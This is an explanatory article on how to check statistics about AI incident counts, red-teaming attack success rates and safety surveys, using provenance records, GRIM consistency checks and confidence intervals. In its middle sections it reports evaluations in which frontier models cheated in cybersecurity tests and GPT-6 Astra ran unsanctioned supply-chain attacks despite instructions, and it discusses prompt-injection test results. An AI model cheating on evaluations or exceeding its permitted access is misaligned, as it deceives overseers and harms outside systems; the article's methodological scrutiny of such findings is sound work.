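# Checking precise statistics on AI incidents, red-teaming and safety surveys: the records an outside reader needs

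## What a precise figure rests on

Claims about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often include exact numbers. These include counts of incidents in which an AI system did harm, success rates from red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weak points), and summaries of survey answers. Each number depends on decisions about what to collect, what to count and what to leave out. An outsider who wants to check a number needs its provenance records, which are any documents or data files that show how it was produced, from raw observation to printed figure.

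Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compendium from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports 362 AI incidents in 2025. The figure comes from the AI Incident Database, an open repository of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. To check it, a reader needs the database as it stood on the day of the count and the editors' rule for admitting a case. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers with ten attempts broke through the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model 33.6% of the time. To check that, the reader needs a record of the attempts and the verdict on each. In a survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a question about the chance of human extinction was 5%. Checking this requires the questionnaire, the list of people invited and their answers.

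### The parts of a figure

Figures like these have up to six parts: the thing counted, the base, the counting rule, the period, the exclusions and the calculation. Each part has its own record, and a problem with one can make the figure misleading even if the others are sound.

It isn't always obvious what a figure counts. The AI Incident Database counts incidents. An incident is one harmful or nearly harmful event, and the editors decide what belongs to the same event. A report is a single source document about that event, so a chatbot scandal covered in forty news articles would count as one incident and forty reports. To check a figure from the database, a reader needs its written definition of an incident. Red-teaming studies usually measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. Some testers count attack goals, such as making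 the model leak a password, and others count each attempt at a goal, so the test protocol has to state which.

The base of a percentage is the total number of cases, attempts or respondents it is calculated from. A plain count such as 362 has no base, though a reader can still ask how many submissions the editors looked at. The choice of base can change a percentage considerably. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests) includes a test of attacks on a web-browsing version of the model. Anthropic divided the number of successful attacks by the number each model encountered, because models navigate websites differently and so encounter different numbers of planted instructions. In a hypothetical test where testers plant 100 attacks and a model encounters 60, of which 6 succeed, the rate is 10% on Anthropic's base and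 6% on the base of all attacks planted. Both figures are correct, but an outsider can calculate them only from the evaluation log, which is the stored record of a test run with the inputs, outputs, settings, errors and scores for each sample.

The counting rule decides whether a given case goes into the total. At the AI Incident Database, human editors check whether each submission meets a threshold of AI involvement. The OECD runs a separate monitor that uses an automated pipeline to gather incidents from news in many languages. It counted 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the Incident Database's total for all of 2025. In a red-teaming test, the rule consists of a judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and an attempt budget, which is the number of tries an attacker gets at a goal before the testers score it as a failure. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 4.5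 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, so the rate is close to meaningless without the budget. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) puts the rate for Claude Opus 5 at 2.0% within 15 attempts, but that result comes from a different benchmark with a different budget, so subtracting 2.0 from 33.6 does not measure progress.

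The reader needs to know the dates a figure covers and what those dates refer to. "Incidents in 2025" could mean events that happened that year or entries that editors filed that year. A test result applies to one version of a model, and a survey result applies to the weeks when researchers collected answers.

Exclusions are cases removed before the calculation, such as duplicate incidents, test runs that crashed, and respondents who clicked through the questionnaire in ninety seconds. To check them, a reader needs a list of the dropped cases with a reason for each. Finally, the calculation may be a simple sum, or it may involve weights and a choice of average. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 21.2%. A reader with the raw answers and the formula can tell which one a headline used.

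All six parts describe the number itself and leave out who did the work. *PROV-DM* (2013), a general data model from the web's standards body, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), covers both. It defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing a piece of data. Entities are things such as a file of survey answers. Activities, such as interviewing or grading, use entities and generate new ones. Agents are responsible for what happened. An agent can be a piece of software with its own provenance, and W3C gives the example of a grammar checker with a vendor and a version history. A model that grades attacks is also an agent of this kind. Anthropic used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge in the browser test, so that model's name and version, and the instructions it received, are part of the result's provenance.

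W3C also cautions that a product is not necessarily derived from everything used while making it. If a painter mixes paint that never reaches the canvas, the painting is not derived from that paint. Similarly, a report may list a database among its sources even though a particular number in the report came from somewhere else.

### Four levels of checking

An outsider can check a figure at four levels: tracing it to its source, recomputing it from the released data, rerunning the same procedure, and replicating it by testing the claim with new data. The last two differ by type of figure. To rerun an incident total, a second team of editors would apply the same rule to the same submissions. Replicating it would mean searching for incidents afresh through other sources. Rerunning a red-teaming test means sending the same attacks to the same model under the same settings, while replicating it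 means using new attacks. A survey team reruns its study by sending the same questionnaire to people from the same list, and replicates it by using a new list or rephrasing a question.

The established vocabulary is less tidy. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent computational results from the same input data, steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question but each collect their own data. Recomputing matches the first definition and replicating matches the second. A rerun falls somewhere between them, because a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, so repeating the test produces new data from the same design. It is closest to what the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM)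 labels "Results Reproduced", which involves a different team using the same experimental setup. But ACM swapped its definitions of reproducibility and replicability in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains, and the National Academies found that disciplines use the terms in contradictory ways. Anyone who reads that a result "has been reproduced" therefore needs to find out what the writer did.

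A mismatch also means different things in recomputation and replication. The National Academies expect recomputation to give nearly exact agreement in many cases, so a different answer points to an error or a missing record. Replication may give only some degree of agreement, and a failure to replicate can reflect a real difference in the world as well as a mistake.

Tracing a figure to its source is the easiest check, and it still catches errors. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* gives the same three rates for Opus 4.5 (4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%) but attributes them to attacks in coding environments by Shade, an adaptive attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan. In the system card, Anthropic reports the Shade coding tests only at one attempt and at 200, and the rates for Opus 4.5 are 0.7% and 17.5% in its standard mode and lower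 with extended thinking. The results at one, ten and a hundred attempts come from another Gray Swan product, the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, whose attacks come from a public competition, so VentureBeat's attribution is wrong. Anthropic also has two charts for this benchmark. One covers only instructions hidden in outside data, and the other adds direct attacks on the model, which raised the success rates, so a careful citation of 33.6% would name the chart.

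The incident total can be traced to its source in two steps, but the source keeps changing. Our World in Data, a website that charts research data, carries the series with a machine-readable label that attributes it to the AI Incident Database via the AI Index, in a dataset version of 20 April 2026. Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that the number of incidents keeps changing, even for past years, so its totals may not match those on the database's own site. Someone who counts the 2025 entries today and gets a different total, say 370, has not shown that the published figure is wrong. W3C illustrates the general problem with a daily weather report, whose underlying data change from one day to the next. A snapshot, which is a dated and fixed copy of the database, solves this problem.

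Agreement at the upper levels also has limits. Suppose a test log holds 1,000 attacks, of which 20 succeeded, and the judge flags those 20 plus 10 harmless cases. The published rate is 3.0%, but the true rate is 2.0%. Recomputing the rate from the judge's labels gives 3.0% again, and a rerun with the same judge will probably give a similar figure. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Anthropic states that the judge in its browser test misses almost no successful attacks but may report some that did not succeed. A rerun can also match the published figure when a replication would not. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give false comfort, since a model may withstand all of them and still be vulnerable to new ones.

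In statistics, the estimand is the quantity in the world that a reported figure is meant to estimate. If 362 is meant as the number of AI incidents included in one database under its editors' rule, a reader can check it against a good snapshot of that database. But reproducing the count would not show how much harm AI did in 2025, because the database leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases, as Stanford HAI notes.

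### A written standard for the records

Survey researchers have done more than most to write down which records they owe outsiders. Members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) last amended its code of conduct, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), in June 2026. The code requires researchers to disclose enough for "independent review and verification of research claims", whatever method they used. Members pledge to follow it, and AAPOR expects the same of everyone else in the field.

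Its disclosure rules work on three clocks. Twelve items are due the moment results come out:

- the data collection strategy
- the sponsor and whoever did the research
- the measurement instruments, including the wording of questions
- the population under study
- the way the researchers drew and recruited the sample
- the modes of data collection
- the dates
- the number of completed interviews and the precision of the results
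- the weighting
- the processing of the data and the checks on its quality
- a statement of limitations
- any use of AI in collecting or processing the data

Researchers must also make a reasonable effort to save readers from searching through several documents or links. These items cover the thing counted, the counting rule, the period, most of the exclusions and part of the base.

Researchers must also release seven further items within 30 days of a request, if they are not already public. These include the training and supervision of interviewers and coders, the screening procedures, the unweighted number of respondents behind each subgroup estimate, and specifications detailed enough for others to replicate an index or a statistical model. The summary of what became of each sampled person (answered, refused, could not be reached) may be the most useful item for an outside checker, who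 can use it to calculate the response rate, the completed answers divided by the eligible people invited. If researchers cannot provide the summary, they have to explain why and list the gap as a limitation.

The third deadline applies to the data. AAPOR describes a shared expectation that researchers will give access to datasets on request, after removing anything that could identify a respondent. They may withhold the data for up to a year to finish their own analysis first. If the data cannot be released, whoever commissioned the research should publicly explain why. This expectation is weaker than the rules on the other items, although outside readers need the data to recompute a figure.

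AAPOR applies the same rules to content analysis, the systematic sorting and counting of texts or broadcasts, which includes counting AI incidents in news reports. Researchers must disclose the scheme they used to categorise the content, or say that they had none. They must also name the unit of analysis and the source, give the dates of the content, and state the rules for including and excluding material. If people did the coding, researchers must report the number of coders and any estimate of how far they agreed. AAPOR has no authority over the editors of an incident database, but they could use these items as a list of what to publish beside an annual total. The Code fits red-teaming less closely because it does not cover attacks on a model, though the duty to report agreement between coders applies easily to the people or models that judge whether an attack worked.

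Disclosure does not certify that a study is good. The Code bars members from citing their adherence as proof of professional competence, because the association does not certify anyone's competence, and it leaves recommendations on best practice to other documents. AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative*, a voluntary programme that recognises organisations for routine disclosure and reviews them every two years, does not judge the quality or rigour of the methods disclosed. A pollster who recruits volunteers through a link on a campaign website, and openly says so, can satisfy the disclosure rules, but the reader can then see how the sample was recruited.

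The table shows how the six parts apply to each kind of figure. The sampling frame, in the last column, is the list or source from which researchers draw respondents.

| Part of the figure | Incident total | Attack success rate | Survey median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing counted | Definition of an incident; the reports behind each one | Test protocol (goals or attempts) | Exact wording of the question |
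| Base | Submissions received, accepted or not | Evaluation log with every attempt | Sampling frame; outcome of each invitation |
| Counting rule | Inclusion criteria; editors' guide | Attempt budget; judge's instructions and labels | Answer options; rules for coding answers |
| Period | Dated snapshot; meaning of the date field | Model version; test dates | Dates of data collection |
| Exclusions | Log of rejected and merged entries | List of crashed or dropped runs | Discarded responses, with reasons |
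| Calculation | Query or script behind the total | Scoring script | De-identified answers, weights and code |

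## Testing a figure with nothing but the published numbers

A reader can test some figures before asking anyone for records, because a percentage of a small group can take only certain values. Among 20 people the possible shares are 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%, so a report that 37% of them agreed contains a mistake. Nick Brown and James Heathers formalized this check in 2017 as the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which they designed for averages of whole-number answers. The mean of 20 such answers has to be a multiple of 0.05, so it cannot be 3.42. The test also covers percentages, because a percentage is an average of answers scored 0 or 1.

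### Which percentages are possible

For a base of n cases there are n + 1 possible counts, from 0 to n, and so n + 1 possible percentages. The test takes three steps:

1. Write down the range that the printed figure covers. With one decimal place, 5.2% stands for anything from 5.15% to 5.25%.
2. Multiply both ends by the base. For 77 cases this gives 3.97 and 4.04.
3. Look for a whole number in between. Here it is 4, so the figure passes.

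Free software can run the same check on a whole table at once. The scrutiny package for the statistics language R has one function for single figures and another for lists of them, both described in its guide, *GRIM*.

The test is powerful only when the percentage is based on a small number of cases. There are 1,001 percentages with one decimal place, from 0.0 to 100.0, and 77 cases can produce only 78 of them, so a percentage chosen at random would fail more than nine times in ten. With 1,000 or more cases, every percentage is possible and none can fail. If the report prints whole percentages, the same is true with 100 or more cases.

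For a mid-sized base, passing this test is only weak evidence that the base is correct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five models for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The article gives only percentages for the other four: 11.4%, 12.6%, 9.1% and 7.8%. All four are possible with 475 runs (54, 60, 43 and 37 cases). But a random percentage with one decimal place would be possible with 475 runs almost half the time, and four random percentages would all be possible about one time in 20, so this result is mild evidence that the institute ran each model 475 times.

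The test does not work on weighted percentages. Pollsters often count some respondents more heavily than others, so the result need not be a whole number of people divided by n. An average of several percentages has the same problem. Rounding is a smaller problem. Most spreadsheets round 6.25 up to 6.3, while Python's built-in round function rounds exact halves to the nearest even digit and returns 6.2. Few reports specify their rounding convention, so a careful tester accepts both results.

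### A trial that passes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a set of biology tasks. One group had ordinary internet access, and the other could also use the leading models of the time. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. According to the abstract, 5.2% of the LLM group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the sequence.

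Each percentage must be a share of its own group, because 6.6% is impossible with all 153 people as the base, where 10 people would be 6.5% and 11 would be 7.2%. The abstract leaves out the group sizes, but a reader can work them out because only one way of splitting 153 people into two groups yields both percentages. The split is 77 with the models and 76 without, which the paper's results section confirms. The counts are 4 of 77 and 5 of 76.

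A reader can also use the counts to check the paper's risk ratio and P value. Dividing 4/77 by 5/76 gives 0.79, the printed risk ratio. The team used a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability that chance alone would put at least four of the nine successful people in the LLM group. That probability is 0.759, which matches the P value in the abstract.

The apparent disadvantage for people with access to a model, 5.2% against 6.6%, is a difference of one person in the counts. Two more successes in the LLM group would have raised its rate to 7.8% and reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that few people finished, and they later added a post hoc statistical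 model that pools all five tasks. It estimates that access to an LLM multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An outsider cannot check that estimate from the printed numbers, because the model needs each participant's results.

The same arithmetic raises a question about a secondary result. For the cell culture task, the abstract gives pass rates of 68.8% and 55.3%, which can only be 53 of 77 and 42 of 76. A second analysis kept only the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, and its counts are 51 of 64 and 40 of 64. So four people who passed the task, two in each group, were among the 25 left out of the second analysis. Yet the paper describes those 25 as "treated as non-completers" in the full analysis. The phrase probably covers only tasks that they had not finished when they dropped out. A reader could check this in the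 analysis plan, which the team registered before learning who was in which group.

### Recovering a missing base

Some reports give percentages without the totals behind them. In September 2026 AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's models, during a security exercise, would attack outside software they had no permission to touch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The whole test was simulated, with the safeguards that normally block such activity switched off.

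A rate of 29.2% requires at least 24 runs (7 attacks), and 6.3% requires at least 16 (1 attack, or exactly 6.25%, rounded up). If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol.

Any multiple of 48 runs per model fits the percentages equally well, such as 28 and 6 attacks in 96 runs, so they don't establish that the institute ran each model 48 times. The figure of 48 also depends on rounding 6.25 up to 6.3. If the institute's software rounds it down to 6.2, the smallest shared base is 253. The models also may not have had equal numbers of runs. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that the 0% for GPT-5.5 came from a smaller set of tests. AISI has also released a tool called optstop, which produces unequal bases by design because it keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high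 and stops it where the estimate is precise enough.

Other published details make a base of 48 look less likely. The institute explains in its own report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), that it measured the behaviour with the 90 scenarios remaining after early testing. One run of each could not produce the published figure, since 26 of 90 is 28.9% and 27 of 90 is 30.0%. A later AISI study of a different model, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), uses 100 scenarios, and one run of each would give only whole percentages. So the institute either ran some scenarios more than once, left some out, or calculated the figure in another way.

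Financial Express also reports the counts behind two results. Astra completed attacks in 26 of 50 runs under the earlier instructions, and in 4 of 49 when the institute stated explicitly that anything not listed was off limits. If the headline figure includes those 50 runs, it covers at least 26 attacks, and a rate of 29.2% then requires at least 89 runs. That would rule out 48 and make 96 the first candidate that fits both models. Without the number of runs for each model, a reader can only guess at the base.

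### How much a small base can support

The base matters because it determines how far a rate could be from the truth by chance alone. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, which the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It collects all the true rates that would make the observed result unsurprising. For an observed share p in n runs, its two ends are

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

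where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 14 attacks in 48 runs, p is 0.2917 and z²/n is 0.080. The top of the fraction comes to 0.332 plus or minus 0.135 and the bottom to 1.080, which gives an interval from 18% to 43%.

The simpler textbook alternative is p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). The margins of error printed beside survey results usually come from this formula, but it works badly for small counts. For 3 attacks in 48 runs, its lower end is −0.6%, which is impossible, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 2% to 17%.

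The table gives the Wilson intervals for three bases that fit the published percentages.

| Runs per model | GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 attacks; 18% to 43% | 3 attacks; 2% to 17% |
| 96 | 28 attacks; 21% to 39% | 6 attacks; 3% to 13% |
| 480 | 140 attacks; 25% to 33% | 30 attacks; 4% to 9% |

Even at 48 runs the two intervals come close but do not overlap, so the finding that Astra did this more often than Sol does not depend on the missing denominator, but any claim about how much more often does. The printed percentages suggest a factor of nearly five, and 48 runs are too few to estimate that precisely. The effect of the stricter instructions is better supported, because 4 of 49 gives an interval from 3% to 19% and 26 of 50 gives one from 39% to 65%.

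All these intervals assume that runs are independent. Several attempts at one goal, or several runs of one scenario, tend to have similar results, which makes the real uncertainty greater than the calculated intervals show.

The number of trials matters most when the reported figure is 0%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three. No attacks in 30 runs is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and no attacks in 300 with up to about 1%. For GPT-5.5, zero attacks in fewer than about 48 runs would not exclude the 6.3% measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few runs, the two models might behave alike even though "none" and "6.3%" look clearly different.

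The rule also works for a perfect score if you count failures. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest network exercise in all 12 runs. Three divided by 12 is 25%, so the true success rate could be as low as about 75%. The approximation is rough for so few runs, and the exact bound is 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that went to completion, but an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. Its score is 100% if that run is excluded from the total and 92% if it is included.

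### What the arithmetic cannot show

Passing these tests shows only that a figure is possible. The 12 successes out of 12 are arithmetically consistent, but Mathur also quotes the institute's admission that a misconfiguration gave the models more access at the start than intended. This made the exercise easier than its designers had planned, and no calculation on the published numbers would have revealed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records in its change log that on 22 September the company revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. By then, the first scores had been public for almost three weeks.

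A failed test is weak evidence of anything worse than carelessness. Someone who types 2.5% instead of 5.2% produces a figure that is impossible for 77 people. Copying a percentage correctly but attaching the wrong base can also produce an impossible figure, as with 6.6% and the trial's 153 participants. If one person leaves a question unanswered, the base for that row of a table can be lower without any note. Fabricated data can fail too, but the test cannot distinguish fraud from a mistake, so its users call a failure an inconsistency and leave the cause open. The sensible next step is to ask the authors for the count and base behind the figure.

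## Recounting a total of AI incidents

A reader cannot check a plain count by arithmetic alone, because any whole number is possible. Stanford HAI reports 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. To check either total, a reader has to recount the entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID).

### What the editors count

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out the rules that editors follow. The current text is version 2, dated 1 October 2026. Each incident has a numbered record, the incident ID, which any number of reports can support. The guide separates incidents from two other categories:

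- An issue is a hazard that has not yet led to a known harm, such as a paper showing that a model is open to a certain attack.
- A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident, with similar causes and similar harm.

The annual total counts incidents, not the reports about them. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database held more than 5,000 reports, while its incident IDs had reached 1361 by the end of January. That is nearly four reports per incident, so counting reports would make the total almost four times too high.

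Atherton and McGregor do not say outright whether a variant adds to the total. They let editors create a new incident instead of a variant when combining repeated events would hide something important, such as a different place or response. This implies that a variant normally does not get its own incident ID.

To admit a case as an incident, an editor needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, some harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The editor checks the causal link with a but-for test, judging whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only cause or the main one. If a company's AI programme exposes employee data because of a problem with ordinary access controls, the case does not qualify, since AI was the purpose of the programme but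 did not cause the leak.

An event is a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, that usually isn't a near harm, because the safeguard worked as designed.

Editors record what public sources claim without judging whether the claims are true. The total of 362 is therefore a count of documented allegations, some of which courts or regulators have confirmed.

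### How each rule changes a total

Suppose someone looking for AI incidents in 2025 finds 13 documents. The cases in this table are invented, and each row applies one more of the editors' rules.

| Rule | Effect on the invented cases | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| None (count every document) | 13 articles, filings and notices | 13 |
| Many reports to one incident | Three articles and a regulator's notice describe one robotaxi hitting a cyclist, and two other events have two documents each | 8 |
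| Harm beyond inconvenience | A chatbot was offline for an afternoon | 7 |
| Issues kept separate | A paper shows that a model could leak passwords, but nobody has exploited the weakness | 6 |
| But-for test | A thief used a stolen password to take data that a company had collected for AI training | 5 |
| Variants | A second robotaxi with the same software hit another cyclist in the same way | 4 |
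| Campaigns and their parts | One record covers a gang of voice-cloning scammers, and one victim's case gets a record of its own | 5 |
| Incident date | A lawyer filed a brief with made-up citations in November 2024, and a newspaper reported it in March 2025 | 4 |
| Removal after later reporting | The forensic analysis that identified a video as a deepfake turns out to be a forgery | 3 |

Of these rules, only the campaign rule raises the total. A coordinated operation can be a single incident if it has the same actors, tools, targets and aim throughout. Editors can also create a separate record for an event within it if that event has its own useful date, victim, place or consequence. The same report may support both records, so one victim's loss can appear in two entries. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to link such records as related incidents and not to create one for every post or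 target.

This leaves much to editors' judgement. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a quarterly list of new entries, includes six separate incidents of reportedly AI-generated or AI-altered videos about Kosovo politics, all dated between 5 and 15 May 2026. An editor who saw evidence that a single operation was behind several of them could have created fewer records. The guide's rules are also only defaults, and editors who depart from them on such questions are supposed to leave a brief note. A recount should include those notes, because they explain entries that otherwise look like mistakes.

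### Which year an incident belongs to

Editors give each incident one date. They use the highest item on this list that the sources support:

1. the day the harmful event happened
2. the day harm first occurred in an ongoing episode
3. the earliest identifiable event in a connected series
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation
5. the first public report of the harm
6. the publication date of the main source

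A reader could therefore count an incident by at least three dates, which can be years apart: the incident date, the publication dates of its reports and the day an editor created the record. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 lists the wrongful arrest of a woman by Maryland police who allegedly relied on a facial recognition lead. The incident date is 23 June 2021, so the case counts towards 2021 by incident date but towards 2026 by the date its record was created.

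Even the incident date is sometimes approximate. Three unrelated entries in the same roundup are dated 1 May 2025, which suggests that the editors knew only the month. An approximate date in May is unlikely to affect a yearly total, but a case known only to have happened around the turn of the year could be counted in either year. Another three entries have no date in the list, so filtering by year would miss them.

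### The recount step by step

A recount of the 2025 total has six steps, and Stanford HAI publishes only some of what they require.

1. Find the inclusion rule that applied at the time. Stanford HAI mentions a "defined threshold of AI involvement" without stating it. Version 2 of the guide appeared more than five months after the AI Index, so the relevant text is version 1.
2. Obtain the snapshot nearest to the cut-off date. The AI Incident Database offers its complete contents for download. Neither Stanford HAI's chart nor its footnotes give a cut-off date. The source line under the chart reads "AI Incident Database (AIID), 2025", although nobody could have finished counting 2025 before the year was over.
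3. Choose the date field. The chart's title refers to "reported" incidents, which could mean any of the three dates.
4. Filter for 1 January to 31 December 2025. The chart comes with no query or script.
5. Remove merged entries. When two records turn out to describe the same incident, editors can retire one ID and redirect it to the other, and a careless count would include both.
6. Compare the result with 362 and list the entries behind any difference.

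The chart and its notes give the source, what was counted, the years and a warning that totals change. A reader who needs the cut-off date, the date field and the filter should look in the AI Index's appendix and then write to its authors.

Stanford HAI seems to count incidents by the date they happened rather than the date they were entered. It warns that totals can change for past years as well as the latest one. If it counted by date of entry, a finished year could lose incidents through merges but never gain any, so the warning would make less sense.

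Incident IDs can also partly substitute for a missing snapshot, because they rise in order of entry. Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 ends at ID 1361, and the one for February to April 2026 ends at 1470. The AI Index came out between those two points, on 13 April. A reader can therefore count the incidents dated 2025 in today's database twice, once with IDs up to 1361 and once with IDs up to 1470. If 362 falls between the two results, it fits a count by incident date made between the end of January and publication. This method cannot restore entries that editors have since merged, redated or removed, so it would not be alarming if 362 fell just outside that range.

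The pace of new entries does not show which date Stanford HAI used. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) reports that the editors created 101 entries, IDs 1153 to 1253, from August to October 2025. They created another 108 over the next three months, for a total of 209 in half a year. That pace would produce about 418 entries in a full year, but the editors may have worked more slowly in early 2025, so a total of 362 is plausible with either date.

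### Why the total for a past year changes

Nobody appears to have published a full recount of the 362 incidents. The closest is Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026, which lists 148 new incident IDs, all created after the AI Index came out. Of the first 122, 37 have incident dates in 2025 and four in 2024. If Stanford HAI counted by incident date, those 37 entries would have raised the 2025 total to 399 by the end of July, 10% above the published figure. Merges and removals would lower that total slightly, and any 2025 incidents among the other 26 entries would raise it.

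Some late entries exist because an editor went looking for them. Six of the 37 come from Kosovo. Atherton followed up reports about election videos there, then worked backwards through local coverage. In the previous quarter, Atherton's similar searches of Balkan and south-eastern European media turned up reported deepfake scams from Croatia and Bulgaria dating from 2023 and 2024. So the total for a past year depends partly on where the editors have searched since.

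Other changes come from maintenance. Editors may find a better source and change an incident's date from that of a lawsuit to that of the original harm, which can move it to a different year. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify the case or remove it. Retagging changes subtotals but not the annual total. For example, when editors merge two records for the same company, that company's incident count can rise without any new incidents.

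For this reason, Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date of the export or visit behind any such count. Their own editors use snapshots to find records that need attention, then check the live page before changing anything, because snapshots may lag behind the live site. An outsider checking an old figure should instead trust the snapshot, because the live site contains later additions.

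Saved copies of the annual totals are less useful than saved copies of the records. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) copies the AI Index series and repeats the warning about past years. The previous edition, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), has a similar note, a retrieval date of 8 April 2025 and an archived copy. These pages show what Stanford HAI published and when, but they contain no incidents to recount. They are also a poor guide to the inclusion rule, because the 2025 page describes the entries as cases of "ethical misuse of AI" and the 2026 page as cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm.

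The other published figure, 233 incidents for 2024, also appeared in Stanford HAI's 2025 report. It would be odd for a year of additions and merges to leave that total unchanged, so perhaps Stanford HAI carried the old figure forward. If so, someone who recounts both years from one recent snapshot will probably find more than 233 incidents in 2024, in which case their counts won't match the published pair. Counting incidents by the date they were entered would also explain the match, though it fits badly with the warning about past years.

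An interim count provides a weak check on the 2025 figure of 362. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, citing the database, wrote in January that incidents in the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. If the 2024 total was 233, there were at least 234 incidents by the end of October 2025, which is consistent with 362 but also with many other full-year totals.

### Why the OECD's figure is so much larger

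The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, uses software to make the decisions that AIID leaves to editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those covering the same story into "events". It passes summaries of the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day, to OpenAI's language models. GPT-4o mini discards events that seem irrelevant, and GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated events.

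The models then classify each article by its full content, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labeled an incident is relabeled a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and another model, o3-mini, determines whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, the monitor creates a new entry.

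The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. If a robotaxi hit a cyclist in March, the cyclist sued in June and a regulator fined the company in October, AIID's editors would attach all the coverage to one incident dated March. The OECD's monitor could record up to three incidents in three months, unless o3-mini linked them.

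The 362 are events that editors have defined and assigned to a year, whereas the 435 are clusters of news coverage from one month that language models have labelled as harm. The 435 was also a peak, so multiplying it by 12 would exaggerate the annual pace.

A comparison over the same months is fairer. Stanford HAI gives the monitor's six-month moving average for January 2026 as 326 incidents a month, which implies about 1,956 incidents from August through January. AIID's editors created 209 incident IDs in the same period. The monitor's count is more than nine times as large, but the totals alone are not enough to determine how much of the gap comes from wider coverage, repeated coverage of the same events, or misclassification.

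Even a low error rate could distort the count, because incidents are rare among the events the software examines. Suppose 10 of a day's 1,000 AI events are real incidents or hazards. If the models wrongly accept just 1% of the other 990, they add about ten false entries and double the count. The OECD publishes no error rates for its current method. It gives the average output as about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The January figure works out at 14 incidents a day, not counting hazards, so an average of 10 for both cannot describe that month.

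The OECD did publish error rates for the method it used before November 2024. The OECD's *Event Registry data* explains that a smaller model, trained on labelled examples, looked for sentences that linked two named things, such as a company and its product, through an AI incident. In tests, 89% of the cases it flagged were correct, and it found 90% of those it should have found. The definition of an incident was also looser, since it covered unexpected events that involved potential harm or a departure from expected performance. The OECD is reclassifying its older entries with the new method. Until it finishes, a chart that runs from 2020 to 2026 combines two definitions and two kinds of software, and the figures for earlier months will keep changing.

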